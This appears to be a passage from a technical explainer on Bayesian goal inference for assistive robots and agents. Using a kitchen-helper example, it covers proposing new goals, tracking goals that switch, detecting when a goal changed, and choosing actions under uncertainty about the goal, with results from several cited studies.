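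If the cook hasn't decided which salad to make, the helper can't learn the choice by watching more closely tonight. Until the cook decides, the helper's best forecast is P(Greek | salad), the probability that a cook who wants a salad will settle on a Greek one. The helper can improve this forecast by learning the cook's habits over many evenings.

### Proposing goals that nobody listed

Six recipes are easy to list, but a real kitchen allows far more, so several systems generate candidate goals while they watch or talk to the person.

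Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, extended Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the particle method described earlier, to do this. They tested it on a version of Block Words in which the person might be spelling any English word of three to eight letters. Their starting point is that people know which subgoals tend to go together, so that seeing someone boil a kettle brings tea to mind. In Block Words, the subgoals are partial words, and a simple statistical model of letter sequences completes them. After every action, the algorithm, Open-Ended SIPS, goes through these steps:

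1. It proposes N new words, usually by completing the stack that the person has just added to.
2. For each new word, it simulates how someone spelling it would have planned from the beginning, and calculates how well this explains all the actions so far. It multiplies the result by the word's prior and divides by the probability of proposing that word.
3. It reweights the words it already had and resamples, as the original method does, keeping at most N words.

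The division in step 2 corrects for how often the letter model suggests each guess. If the model suggests "pink" ten times as often as "sink", then "pink" will appear ten times as often among the particles, and without the division it would gain probability for that reason alone.

The planning step can rule out a guess that fits the letters. When someone has stacked "ink", the letter model suggests "pink". If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" still fits the letters, but someone who wanted the P would be unlikely to cover it.

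Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with the letter model alone and with exact inference over every word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words). The table shows the average probability each method gave to the true word over 16 scenarios. The methods that use particles used 20.

| Method | Probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, quick planner | 0.153 | 7.31 |
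| Exact inference, thorough planner | 0.186 | 37.95 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, quick planner | 0.173 | 0.44 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, thorough planner | 0.204 | 2.14 |
| Letter model alone | 0.147 | 0.001 |

The approximation beats exact inference, which is possible because exact inference is exact only for the assumed model of the person. The researchers had tuned that model to resemble human guesses, not to find the right word as often as possible.

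A hundred people also guessed the words, each seeing half of the scenarios. Open-Ended SIPS matched their guesses best with just two particles. Its overlap with them was then 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.44 between the two halves of the participants. In scenarios built like the "pink" example, participants did much better than the letter model, so they were evidently checking their guesses against the person's actions.

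The method's weakness is that evidence can't overcome a word's low prior until the word has been considered. In one scenario, the word was "chump", but the blocks were placed in an order that suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the two-particle version didn't generate it until then either. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior.

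### Goals in ordinary language

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2024) introduces a method called GOOD, for "goals from open-ended dialogue". GOOD writes each goal as a phrase, such as "a gluten-free cake with strawberries", which a letter model can't generate. It uses a language model both to generate goals and to supply the likelihood.

GOOD starts with a list containing only the "Unspecified Goal". In each round, the assistant asks a question and the person answers. For every goal on the list, the method prompts a language model to role-play as someone with that goal, and measures the probability the model assigns to the person's answer. "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. For the Unspecified Goal, the model plays a person with no stated goal. If the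 answer is most probable under the Unspecified Goal, as it might be when the person says "I'd like something refreshing" and the only other goals listed are cocoa and noodles, the method prompts the language model for new goals. It also removes goals that the language model classifies as irrelevant or that have ranked last for several rounds. It then scores the revised list and passes the top few goals to a planner.

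To test the scoring separately, the researchers took multiple-choice questions with five options and reworded each option four ways, giving 20 candidate goals. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, ranked a version of the right answer first 94.4% of the time, and 93.2% with the Unspecified Goal added. The larger 70B version scored lower, at 88.3% and 86.4%.

The full system worked with simulated users on ten grocery-shopping tasks and five household tasks. It did better than a version that simply asked a language model which goal was most likely. Compared with a planner that received the whole conversation and tracked no goals, GOOD did better on shopping when a language model was the judge, but human judges found no significant difference on either kind of task.

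The method also doesn't perform a full Bayesian update, because it scores only the latest answer, with the earlier conversation as context. Suppose someone says "I can't eat gluten" and then "enough for ten, please". The first answer is strong evidence against an ordinary cake, and the second is almost no evidence either way. A full update would multiply the two likelihoods, which would preserve the effect of the first answer. GOOD has to rely on having already deleted the ordinary cake from its list of possible goals.

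Ma and colleagues later placed the method in an "open-universe assistance game", which replaces the single fixed goal of a standard assistance game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change. The human and the agent share a reward equal to the number of current goals they have satisfied. The cake shopper's "no dairy" is a new goal in the set.

The later version of GOOD also ranks goals differently, using a language model to compare them two at a time. Each goal's score is roughly the share of points it wins. These scores are not posterior probabilities and need not sum to one. On 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison always ranked the right answer first when it was on the list, while asking the model for the most likely goal or for a set of probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to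 33% and the other methods scored between 27% and 37%, because better ranking didn't help when the right answer was missing.

### Newer systems

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for inferring which dish a simulated cook is making from the cook's words and actions. The cook states two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and starts making one of 30 recipes. The robot is not given the list of recipes. A language model proposes dishes and scores how well each fits what the cook has said and done. The table gives the share of steps, across 967 simulated meals, at which the method ranked the true dish first, and the share at which it ranked the dish in its top three.

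| Method | First guess | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 87% |
| GOOD | 57% | 90% |
| Words and actions | 58% | 98% |
| Words and actions, plus questions | 75% | 99% |

GOOD had less evidence because it did not use the cook's actions. Adding them almost always brought the true dish into the top three guesses but hardly improved the first guess. Improving the first guess took about two questions per meal. In one trial with a real robot, someone asked for "something healthy" and began fetching vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and they answered the bowl, which pointed to the salad branch of the tree.

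The robot in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* learns a task from one to three demonstrations. A language model that can also read images writes candidate goals as short programs, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each program, and the language model uses those scores to write better programs. In a simulated test of moving shapes around a table, the robot completed 59% of new layouts after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the language model revised its programs without the planner's scores. On four long tasks with a real robot arm, the planned behaviour was right 57% of the time with the scores and 10% without them. A separate check against behaviour evidently still improves a language model's proposals.

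*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the list of goals and the rules of the world from a description of the situation before inference begins. Ordinary inverse planning then infers the agent's goal. This matched human judgements better than asking the language model directly, and it avoids having to add a new goal partway through inference. But if the list omits the true goal, no later step can add it.

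### What it costs to add a goal late

Bayes' rule moves probability between goals already on the list. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that it does not specify how much belief to give a hypothesis invented to fit the data. A helper that adds a goal halfway through cooking dinner therefore has to decide what prior to give it and whether the cook's earlier actions should count in its favour.

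Suppose a language model suggests tzatziki, a cucumber and yoghurt dip, in response to the chopped cucumber in the six-recipe example. The helper gives tzatziki a prior of 0.1 and the chopping a likelihood of 0.6 if tzatziki is the goal.

| | Tzatziki | Any salad | Any soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding tzatziki | – | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Added, with the cucumber rescored | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Added, without counting the cucumber | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

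Salad stays six times as likely as soup in every row. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) credits Karni and Vierø with the principle that adding a hypothesis should leave the odds among the old ones unchanged, which they call reverse Bayesianism. The principle does not determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get.

The usual way to handle a hypothesis added late, according to the LessWrong entry *problem of old evidence*, is to treat it as if it had been there from the beginning and judge it on all the evidence. Open-Ended SIPS does this, with a prior based on how common each word is. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) also weights each program it proposes to describe someone's behavior by how well it fits the whole history. Rescoring takes extra computation because the helper must go through every earlier action again for each new goal, although it can reuse much of the planning.

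Old evidence can strongly support a new hypothesis. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. After all five test positive, she first considers that the test strips might be contaminated. Even if she gives contamination a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, the five results raise its probability to 98%.

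Wenmackers and Romeijn take a new hypothesis's prior from a catch-all hypothesis, a reserve of probability for "something I haven't thought of". A fixed reserve soon runs low. If it starts at 0.1 and each new goal takes half of what is left, the fifth gets only 0.003. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the size of the reserve unspecified. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) object in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this sets no clear limit on how much probability a new hypothesis can take.

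They also show that rescoring can do lasting harm. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the truth will eventually make the right predictions. That guarantee can fail if new hypotheses keep arriving that fit the past perfectly but get the future wrong, because each one gets a lot of undeserved credit for that fit. A language model that has just read the cook's history could easily produce such goals, like "a cucumber salad made by someone who leaves the feta and uses the blue bowl". The division in Open-Ended SIPS guards against favouring goals that are easy to propose, but it requires knowing the probability of each proposal. Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that their loop does no such principled reweighting.

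*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* deals with overfitting through the prior, which halves with every extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis. The goal with the feta and the blue bowl would therefore start with a much lower probability than "a salad". Sterkenburg and de Heide instead limit a new hypothesis's prior and give it the same likelihood on past data as the agent's own earlier predictions, so past data neither helps nor hurts it. The last row of the table shows the result for tzatziki. This method restores the long-run guarantee, but making dinner doesn't take long, and a helper that ignored the cucumber would discard much of its evidence. Rescoring with a strong preference for simple goals seems better in a kitchen.

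Even then, rescoring assumes that the cook already had the goal while chopping. If the cook thought of tzatziki only after seeing the chopped cucumber, the chopping is evidence for some broader goal, not for tzatziki. Open-Ended SIPS would still count it as evidence for tzatziki because it assumes one goal throughout. An open-universe assistance game can represent the difference because it includes a probability for how the set of goals changes at each step, but GOOD does not estimate that probability.

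## Tracking a goal that may be replaced

In the tree model, an undecided cook could only move from a general goal to one of its more specific versions, but a cook who gives up on a salad and starts a stew moves to a different branch. A helper that assigns zero probability to such moves will keep treating the washed lettuce as evidence about tonight's dinner. It needs to model how one goal replaces another, as well as how people act on their current goal.

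### Predicting a switch before each action

Let b(g) be the helper's belief in goal g after the cook's latest action. By the time the cook acts again, the goal may be different. The helper therefore starts with a prediction, using P(g′ | g), the probability that someone with goal g has goal g′ one step later:

$$b'(g') = \sum_g P(g' \mid g)\, b(g)$$

The sum covers every way in which the cook could now have goal g′, including having had it all along. When the cook takes action a in state s, the helper multiplies each prediction by the likelihood of that action and rescales:

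$$b_{\text{new}}(g') = \frac{P(a \mid s, g')\, b'(g')}{\sum_{g''} P(a \mid s, g'')\, b'(g'')}$$

The result goes into the next prediction. The update for refinement had the same form.

The helper can keep its current belief and discard the rest of the history because it assumes that the chance of a switch depends only on the present goal, and that the cook's next action depends only on the present goal and state. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model because the observer sees only the effects of a hidden goal that can change from step to step.

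In the simplest version, the helper uses one switch probability for all goals and splits it equally among the other goals. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and the cook acts towards the current one with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. The cook then takes ten actions towards A.

An observer who assumes a fixed goal multiplies the odds on A by four each time, which brings them to more than a million to one. Each contrary action divides the odds by four, so the cook has to take ten contrary actions to return the observer to even odds.

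With a switch probability of 0.05, successive actions towards A raise the belief in A from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.93 and 0.97, until it levels off near 0.98. At that level, each prediction lowers the belief by as much as each confirming action raises it. If the cook now acts towards B, the prediction first lowers the belief in A to 0.95 × 0.983 + 0.05 × 0.017, or about 0.93. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.187 for A and 0.052 for B, so the new belief in A is 0.78. A second action towards B lowers it to 0.43.

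| Switch probability | Belief in A after ten actions towards A | After one contrary action | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At 0.5, each prediction returns the belief to even odds, so only the latest action counts.

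A belief that adapts quickly also shifts after a single slip. If the cook still wants A and reaches for the wrong thing once, the belief drops to 0.78 and needs about three more actions towards A to recover. Two slips in a row make the helper favour B. In this example, a cook who never changes goal makes two slips in a row after about 30 actions on average. Lowering the switch probability to 0.01 keeps two slips from having this effect, but delays the response to a real change by one action. No setting removes the problem, because a slip and the first action towards a new goal can look exactly the same.

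The prediction also keeps the probability of every listed goal above zero. With 30 recipes and a switch probability of 0.05, each recipe has a probability of at least 0.0017 before an update. A few distinctive actions can therefore make a recipe probable again after earlier evidence had almost ruled it out.

### A robot arm with a switching filter

Jain and Argall's *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (2019) used this filter, with a switch probability of 0.1, to help people steer a joystick-controlled robot arm towards objects. One version of the filter used only the arm's distance from each object. Another also scored the joystick commands with a Boltzmann model, averaging over two seconds so that brief corrections had less effect.

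The robot based its help on the gap in probability between the two most likely targets. When the gap was 30 percentage points or less, it left the person in full control of the arm. Above that, it took over more of the steering as the gap grew, up to a maximum of 70%. Usefully, this meant the robot steered less when the person changed targets, because the gap closed as its belief moved from one object to another.

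Twelve people who had never operated a robot arm did four tasks, and in one extra trial per task they changed target partway through. Jain and Argall compared the filter with an earlier method that used the arm's whole path and assumed a fixed target. After a change, the fixed-target method often gave a high probability to the wrong object. The version of the filter that used joystick commands did significantly better on a score that penalises confident mistakes. The two methods did not differ significantly in the share of time they identified the right target, and the fixed-target method was slightly ahead when nobody changed target.

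People finished faster with the filter's help than without it. But nobody used the arm with help from the fixed-target method, so the study does not show that allowing for changes saved time. Jain and Argall also left the effect of other switch probabilities to future work.

The same 12 people watched the arm replay 30 recorded movements, eight of which changed target, and named the object it was heading for. The better version of the filter was correct more often than they were. People often said "not sure" where the filter picked an object. This may be sensible for a helper too, since moving towards the wrong object can be worse than not helping.

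### What people infer from a change of direction

The maze study by Baker and colleagues used much the same filter. It found that a changing-goal model fit people's judgements best. In that model, γ is the chance that the dot's destination changes after a move. When γ is 0 the destination is fixed, and when γ is 1 it is redrawn from all the possible destinations after every move, which gives the crude rule based only on the latest movement. The subgoal model instead allows one stop along the way.

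The table adds a third experiment to the two described earlier and shows how well each model's answers correlated with people's:

| | Where is it going now? | Where was it going earlier? | Which way will it go from a new start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

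In the first experiment, the paths that best distinguished the models were in the mazes with a gap in the wall. On some of these paths, the dot went around the wall, although the gap was the quicker way to B, and then made a few moves that suited A and B equally. People still rated A almost twice as likely as B, so they were taking the detour into account, while the latest-move rule rated the two about equally. When the dot then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, but the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely. Only the changing-goal model closely matched people's ratings in both situations.

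The changing-goal model fitted best with γ at 0.25 and β at 2.0. The fixed-goal model needed a lower β of 0.5 because it could account for a turn only as random movement. A designer who wrongly assumes a fixed goal may therefore conclude that people are more erratic than they are.

In the second experiment, people judged where the dot had been heading earlier on its path. Modeling these judgments requires smoothing, which uses later actions as evidence about earlier goals. A fixed-goal model must give the same answer for every moment on a path, and so must the subgoal model, because it infers one overall plan. The best value of γ rose to 0.65. Baker and colleagues suggest that being asked about past goals may have made people more likely to infer a change.

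In the third experiment, 23 people saw one to four complete paths by the same dot, then predicted how it would travel from a different starting point. In some sets, every path made a detour through the same spot. People predicted that the dot would go there again, especially when the detour was large or they had seen it several times. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model could explain each detour as a change of goal, but that gave it no basis for predicting the next one.

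A cook who leaves the stove to let the dog out and then comes back still intends to finish the stew. A switching filter would treat this as two goal replacements. A helper that also considers subgoals could learn that the cook lets the dog out every evening at seven, and leave the stew on the heat.

Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained all the paths in each experiment combined. The changing-goal model explained them best in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. The same models also best matched people's answers in those experiments. An observer can apparently use a person's behaviour over time to infer which kind of model fits that person, as well as which goal they have.

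### Where switch probabilities come from

Jain and Argall chose their switch probability by hand. Baker and colleagues fitted theirs to human judgements, so it describes how readily people watching a moving dot infer that its goal has changed. Neither value measures how often people change goals while cooking.

Designers can measure the switch probability most directly by recording people cooking and asking them to mark each change of goal. Twelve changes in 1,000 actions would give a probability of 0.012 per action. The figure depends on the length of a step, so a helper that updates twice per action needs a value about half as large. Designers can also count how often each goal replaces another, but 30 recipes allow 870 possible switches, and most would never appear in the recordings.

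If nobody has marked the changes, an algorithm has to work out the goals and the switches together. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) sets out such a method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning. It assumes that a person or animal follows one of K reward functions at any moment, with Boltzmann noise, and that a table of probabilities governs the switches between them. The designer chooses K. The algorithm then estimates everything else:

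1. It starts with a guess at the reward functions and the switching table.
2. Using the whole recording, it calculates the probability that each reward function was in force at each step.
3. It re-estimates each reward function from all the actions, weighting each action by the probability from step 2. It also re-estimates the switching table from the expected number of switches of each kind.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

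Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced in 2022, describes the reward as a mixture of several maps of where the animal wants to be. The weights on these maps drift smoothly over time, with no separate switches, so the method suits an animal that is slowly getting thirstier better than a cook who abruptly puts the lettuce back.

A switching table has no memory, so the chance of giving up on a soufflé is the same after one collapse as after four. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the table with a small recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of what has happened. At each step, the method, PRISM, uses this summary to give each of K goals a weight. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed action under that goal's reward function and rescales the results,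 as in Bayes' rule. Estimation alternates between the network and the reward functions, much as in the steps above.

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated traveller who heads for one corner of a grid and sometimes gives up. Each barrier the traveller meets adds 15 percentage points to the chance of giving up, up to 90%, and the barrier count resets to zero after a switch. PRISM's estimates followed this hidden count and switched sharply after repeated barriers. It recovered the rewards slightly more accurately than an older method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Its error was 5.60 against 6.12 on the reward for giving up, and 2.40 against 2.51 on the reward for pressing on.

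They also tested PRISM on recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a reason to go elsewhere. With three goals, PRISM found one reward function for seeking water, one for going home and one for exploring. On recordings held back for testing, its score was equivalent to giving each of the mouse's moves a probability of about 0.52. The equivalent probability was 0.42 for a single reward function and 0.48 for SWIRL, an earlier method that makes rewards depend on a short fixed window of history. The comparison with SWIRL may favor PRISM, because PRISM's network receives each move as input before it weights the goals used to predict that move.

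The switches these methods find may not be changes of mind. A mouse that drinks and then goes home may have planned to do both. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, PRISM separated approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments, most of which are stages of a single task. Other apparent switches may occur because someone is getting better at a task, even though their goal hasn't changed. A kitchen helper that used these switching rates directly would therefore infer too readily that the cook had given up on making dinner.

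PRISM works only on complete recordings. A kitchen helper could use reward functions learned from past evenings, but it would still need a filter to track the person's goal during the current one. Sheng and colleagues tried a variant with explicit switching probabilities, which could in principle run in real time. It fitted the data about as well as PRISM, but its reward functions were harder to interpret.

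### Which earlier actions still count

A switching filter gradually discounts old evidence. In the two-goal example, each prediction moves the belief a tenth of the way back towards 0.5, so if the helper looks away for ten actions, its belief in A falls from 0.98 to 0.67. While the helper is watching, the discounting depends on what it sees. Earlier actions still support the belief as long as the cook keeps acting towards A, but a run of actions towards B quickly outweighs them.

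Dividing the switch probability equally among the other goals also loses information when a replacement is partial. Suppose the helper gives beef stew a probability of 0.98, with 0.01 each for lentil stew and cake, and the cook puts the beef back in the fridge. This action has a likelihood of 0.01 if the goal is still beef stew and 0.2 under either of the others. The switch probability is 0.05 in both rows below, but in the second row most of it goes to the other stew:

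| How a cook who wants a stew switches | Beef stew | Lentil stew | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often to the other stew and to cake | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nine times as often to the other stew as to cake | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

In the second case, the stock and chopped carrots are still evidence for a stew, although the beef no longer is. The probabilities could also depend on the state of the kitchen, since a cook with a pot of hot stock has a reason to choose a dish that uses it. They would have to change if the helper's actions affected what the cook wanted.

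The filter gives the probability of each goal now, but not when the goal changed. Changepoint detection estimates this by comparing the hypothesis that the goal hasn't changed with a separate hypothesis for each time it could have changed. Under each hypothesis that includes a change, actions before the change are evidence about the old goal, and later actions are evidence about the new one.

Take the same two goals, with ten actions towards A followed by three towards B. Compared with no change at all, a change just before the 11th action makes each of the last three actions four times as likely. Its prior odds are 0.05 to 0.95, so it comes out 64 × 0.05/0.95, or about 3.4, times as probable as no change. Doing the same for every possible time, and allowing at most one change, gives:

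| When the goal changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| It has not changed | 0.15 |
| Just before the 13th action | 0.03 |
| Just before the 12th | 0.13 |
| Just before the 11th | 0.51 |
| Just before the 10th | 0.13 |
| Earlier | 0.04 |

The cook's goal most likely changed between the last action towards A and the first action towards B, but this has only about an even chance of being right. The cook may have taken the last action towards A by mistake after changing goals, or the first action towards B by mistake before changing. A helper that picks one time for the change and deletes every action before it will sometimes delete an action that belonged to the new goal. It can avoid this by keeping several possible times and weighting each by its probability.

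Finding when a goal changed is much harder without a list of candidate goals. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, look for the smallest number of switches that can explain behaviour when the reward function could be anything. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. It extends a stretch of time for as long as one fixed reward function can explain all the behaviour within it, then marks a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that this finds the minimum number of switches, and that the running time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

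The proof assumes that the algorithm knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action at each moment. Simulations tested what happens with a limited sample, using tasks of 50 steps in a grid of 25 squares, with five switches at the same times in every run. The agreement score in the table is 1 when the estimated stretches match the true ones perfectly and averages 0 for random guesses.

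| Recorded runs | Agreement with the true switch times | Switches found, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

With less data, the algorithm tends to miss changes because it always prefers the explanation with the fewest changes. A person won't cook the same dinner eight million times and change goals at the same moments each time. The two-goal helper could locate a change from 13 actions because it already knew both goals and how a person would act on each.

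### Keeping the actions that fit the new goal

When a cook switches to a different dish, the actions that still matter may not be the most recent ones. Chopping vegetables at the start may help with the new dish even if turning on the blender a moment ago does not. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose and colleagues therefore have the robot keep up to three candidate subsets of the person's past actions, each a different guess about which actions still matter.

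The robot has a goal bank listing every recipe and a policy bank with many ways of making each one. It updates its candidate subsets as follows:

1. When the person acts, the robot adds the action to every candidate subset.
2. It checks whether all the actions in a subset could belong to a single recipe in the policy bank. If at least one subset passes, the robot assumes that the goal has not changed.
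3. If every subset fails, the robot infers a change. It then ranks the person's earlier actions by generality, meaning how commonly they appear across the different recipes.
4. It drops the least general actions first and looks for subsets that could all belong to one recipe. It adds the latest action to each, and stops when it has three.
5. It imagines how the collaboration might continue from each subset, looking three actions ahead, and chooses an action that does well across all of them.

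Suppose a cook making a berry smoothie fetches berries, turns on the blender and then pours yoghurt into a glass. No recipe on the list fits all three actions, because parfaits don't need a blender and no smoothie recipe starts with yoghurt in the glass. The robot drops the blender action, which is less general than fetching berries because only smoothies use a blender. The remaining two actions fit a fruit parfait, so the robot can help with that without treating the berries as a mistake.

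When choosing its own action in step 5, the robot favours actions that many of the remaining recipes share. Neither partner may repeat an action, so the person is left with actions that distinguish the recipes. The robot also needs a probability for each recipe, but there are too many possible action sequences to calculate these probabilities exactly. Ghose and colleagues trained a classifier on 300,000 simulated sequences to estimate them. The classifier identified the right recipe for 86.8% of sequences it had not seen before.

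The method has no switch probability. It detects a change only through a contradiction, so it does not use the gradual evidence that a filter accumulates. If the cook moves from one salad to another and the next five steps suit both, the robot will not detect the change until the sixth. A slip can also look like a change if it fits none of the subsets. Because the robot always keeps the latest action, it then builds new subsets around the slip and may have to revise them again when the cook carries on as before.

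### Testing the subset method

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot with simulated cooks and 30 recipes for pasta, stews, salads, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. Any recipe could replace any other, which gave 870 pairs of first and second goals. They ran each pair three times with three kinds of cook:

- One kept the same goal throughout.
- One changed recipe once, at a random point, and always took a correct step for the current recipe.
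- One also changed recipe once, but had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step.

When the cook made no mistakes, the average task took 28.7 steps. Ghose and colleagues mainly compared the subset method with Jain and Argall's filter, after adapting it from steering an arm to choosing recipe steps. When the cook kept one goal, both methods generally made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task. When the cook changed recipe, the subset method found the new one sooner, was right more of the time and wasted fewer steps, whether or not the cook made mistakes.

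Two other methods, designed for fixed goals, choose actions that prompt the person to reveal what they want. Both did worse than the subset method after the person's goal changed. Prompting the person is evidently not enough if the robot treats the answer as evidence about a fixed goal.

It is unclear how much of the subset method's advantage over the filter comes from keeping the right history, because the two robots also chose actions differently. Ghose and colleagues attribute the result partly to the filter's short memory of past actions. The filter's belief carries old evidence forward, but the filter cannot reassign an individual past action to the new recipe. However, the filter's robot also chose the action most similar to the person's latest one, while the subset method's robot planned ahead and steered the person towards revealing steps. Ghose and colleagues did not test the filter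 with this better way of choosing actions.

The simulated cooks also switched to each of the 29 other recipes equally often, so the berries on the counter did not make a berry dish more likely to come next. Keeping the old actions could still help the robot recognise which steps were already done. Real cooks probably prefer a new dish that uses what they have prepared. If so, the retained actions would be more informative than in the test.

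In a demonstration with a real robot, a person switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The person was one of the researchers, and took the same opening actions and changed goal at the same moment with both methods. With the subset method, the robot detected the change when the yoghurt went into the glass, then fetched oatmeal and added fruit. The filter identified the smoothie correctly but had trouble recognising the parfait until the last step. Because this was one scripted change by someone who knows how the system works, it is weak evidence of how either method would cope with an ordinary cook.

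The researcher also named each action aloud so that software could match it to the robot's list, which meant the robot did not have to recognise actions by sight. Nobody had to tell the robot the goal. Naming actions aloud would not work on the mason's noisy construction site, and Ghose and colleagues suggest using cameras instead.

The test is simpler than a working kitchen in several other ways. The person and the robot take turns, neither can wait, every step takes the same time, and the robot always knows the full state of the kitchen. The robot needs two to five seconds to choose an action on a powerful graphics card. The goal bank must also contain the new dish. If the cook abandons the smoothie for an omelette that isn't among the bank's 30 recipes, the robot may correctly infer that something has changed, but it can only search for the nearest match.

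## Turning the belief into a reward function

However well a helper tracks the cook's goal, it will usually divide its belief among several dishes, and it still has to choose a single action. One option is to adopt the reward function of the most probable goal and ignore the others. The alternative is to maximise expected reward, which averages the candidate reward functions using the belief b(g) as weights:

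$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_g b(g)\, R_g(s,a)$$

Suppose the helper gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and goal B 0.4. Helping with the right goal earns 10 points and helping with the wrong one loses 20. Neutral preparation, such as clearing the counter, earns 3 either way.

| | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Help with B | −20 | 10 | −8 |
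| Prepare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A helper that adopts R_A will help with A, because under R_A that earns 10 and preparation earns only 3, but on average it will lose 2 points. A helper that maximises expected reward will prepare instead. If b is the belief in A, helping with A has an expected reward of 10b − 20(1 − b), which exceeds 3 only when b is above 0.77. If the penalty for a mistake were 2 points instead of 20, this threshold would fall to 0.42 and both helpers would help with A.

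The two rules also react differently to a change of goal. In the earlier tracking example with a switch probability of 0.05, the belief in A fell from 0.98 to 0.78, 0.43 and 0.16 as the cook took three actions towards B. With the payoffs above, a helper that follows the most probable goal switches from A to B after the second action. A helper that maximises expected reward keeps helping with A after the first action, prepares after the second, and starts on B after the third.

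### When averaging is exact

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent in an MDP can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average without changing its behavior, as long as it can't learn anything more about the reward. This works because a plan's total reward is a sum over steps, so averaging the totals over goals gives the same number as adding up the average reward at each step. A helper that had to plan the whole evening now and carry out the plan without watching the cook would need only the averaged reward function.

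A helper can do better by continuing to watch before it acts. Suppose the cook's next action indicates the true goal with probability 0.8. The action will indicate A with probability 0.56, which raises the belief in A to 0.86 and makes helping with A worth 5.7 points. Otherwise, the belief in B rises to 0.73, which is still too low to justify helping with B, so the helper prepares and earns 3 points. Waiting is therefore worth 0.56 × 5.7 + 0.44 × 3, or about 4.5 points, compared with 3 for preparing immediately. The extra 1.5 points are the value of learning, and the helper should wait if the delay loses less than that. The averaged reward function leaves out this value because it scores future choices using the current belief.

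### Planning over beliefs

To include the value of learning, the helper has to plan over its own future beliefs as well as over states of the kitchen. The value of being in state s with belief b is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\bar R(s,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid s,a,b)\, V(s_o, b_o)\Big]$$

Here, o is what the helper observes next, including the cook's response, and s_o and b_o are the state and belief that follow. The immediate reward is still an average, but the helper chooses each later action using the belief it will hold by then. A model like this, in which part of the state is hidden, is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Planning in a POMDP takes a lot of computation because every possible observation leads to a different belief. With ten possible responses from the cook at each step, looking five steps ahead means considering 100,000 sequences of responses, not counting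 the helper's own options.

Fern and colleagues use a short-cut. They solve a separate MDP for each goal to find Q_g(s, a), which here is the value of the assistant taking action a and then helping as well as possible with g. They then average these values:

$$H(s,a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(s,a)$$

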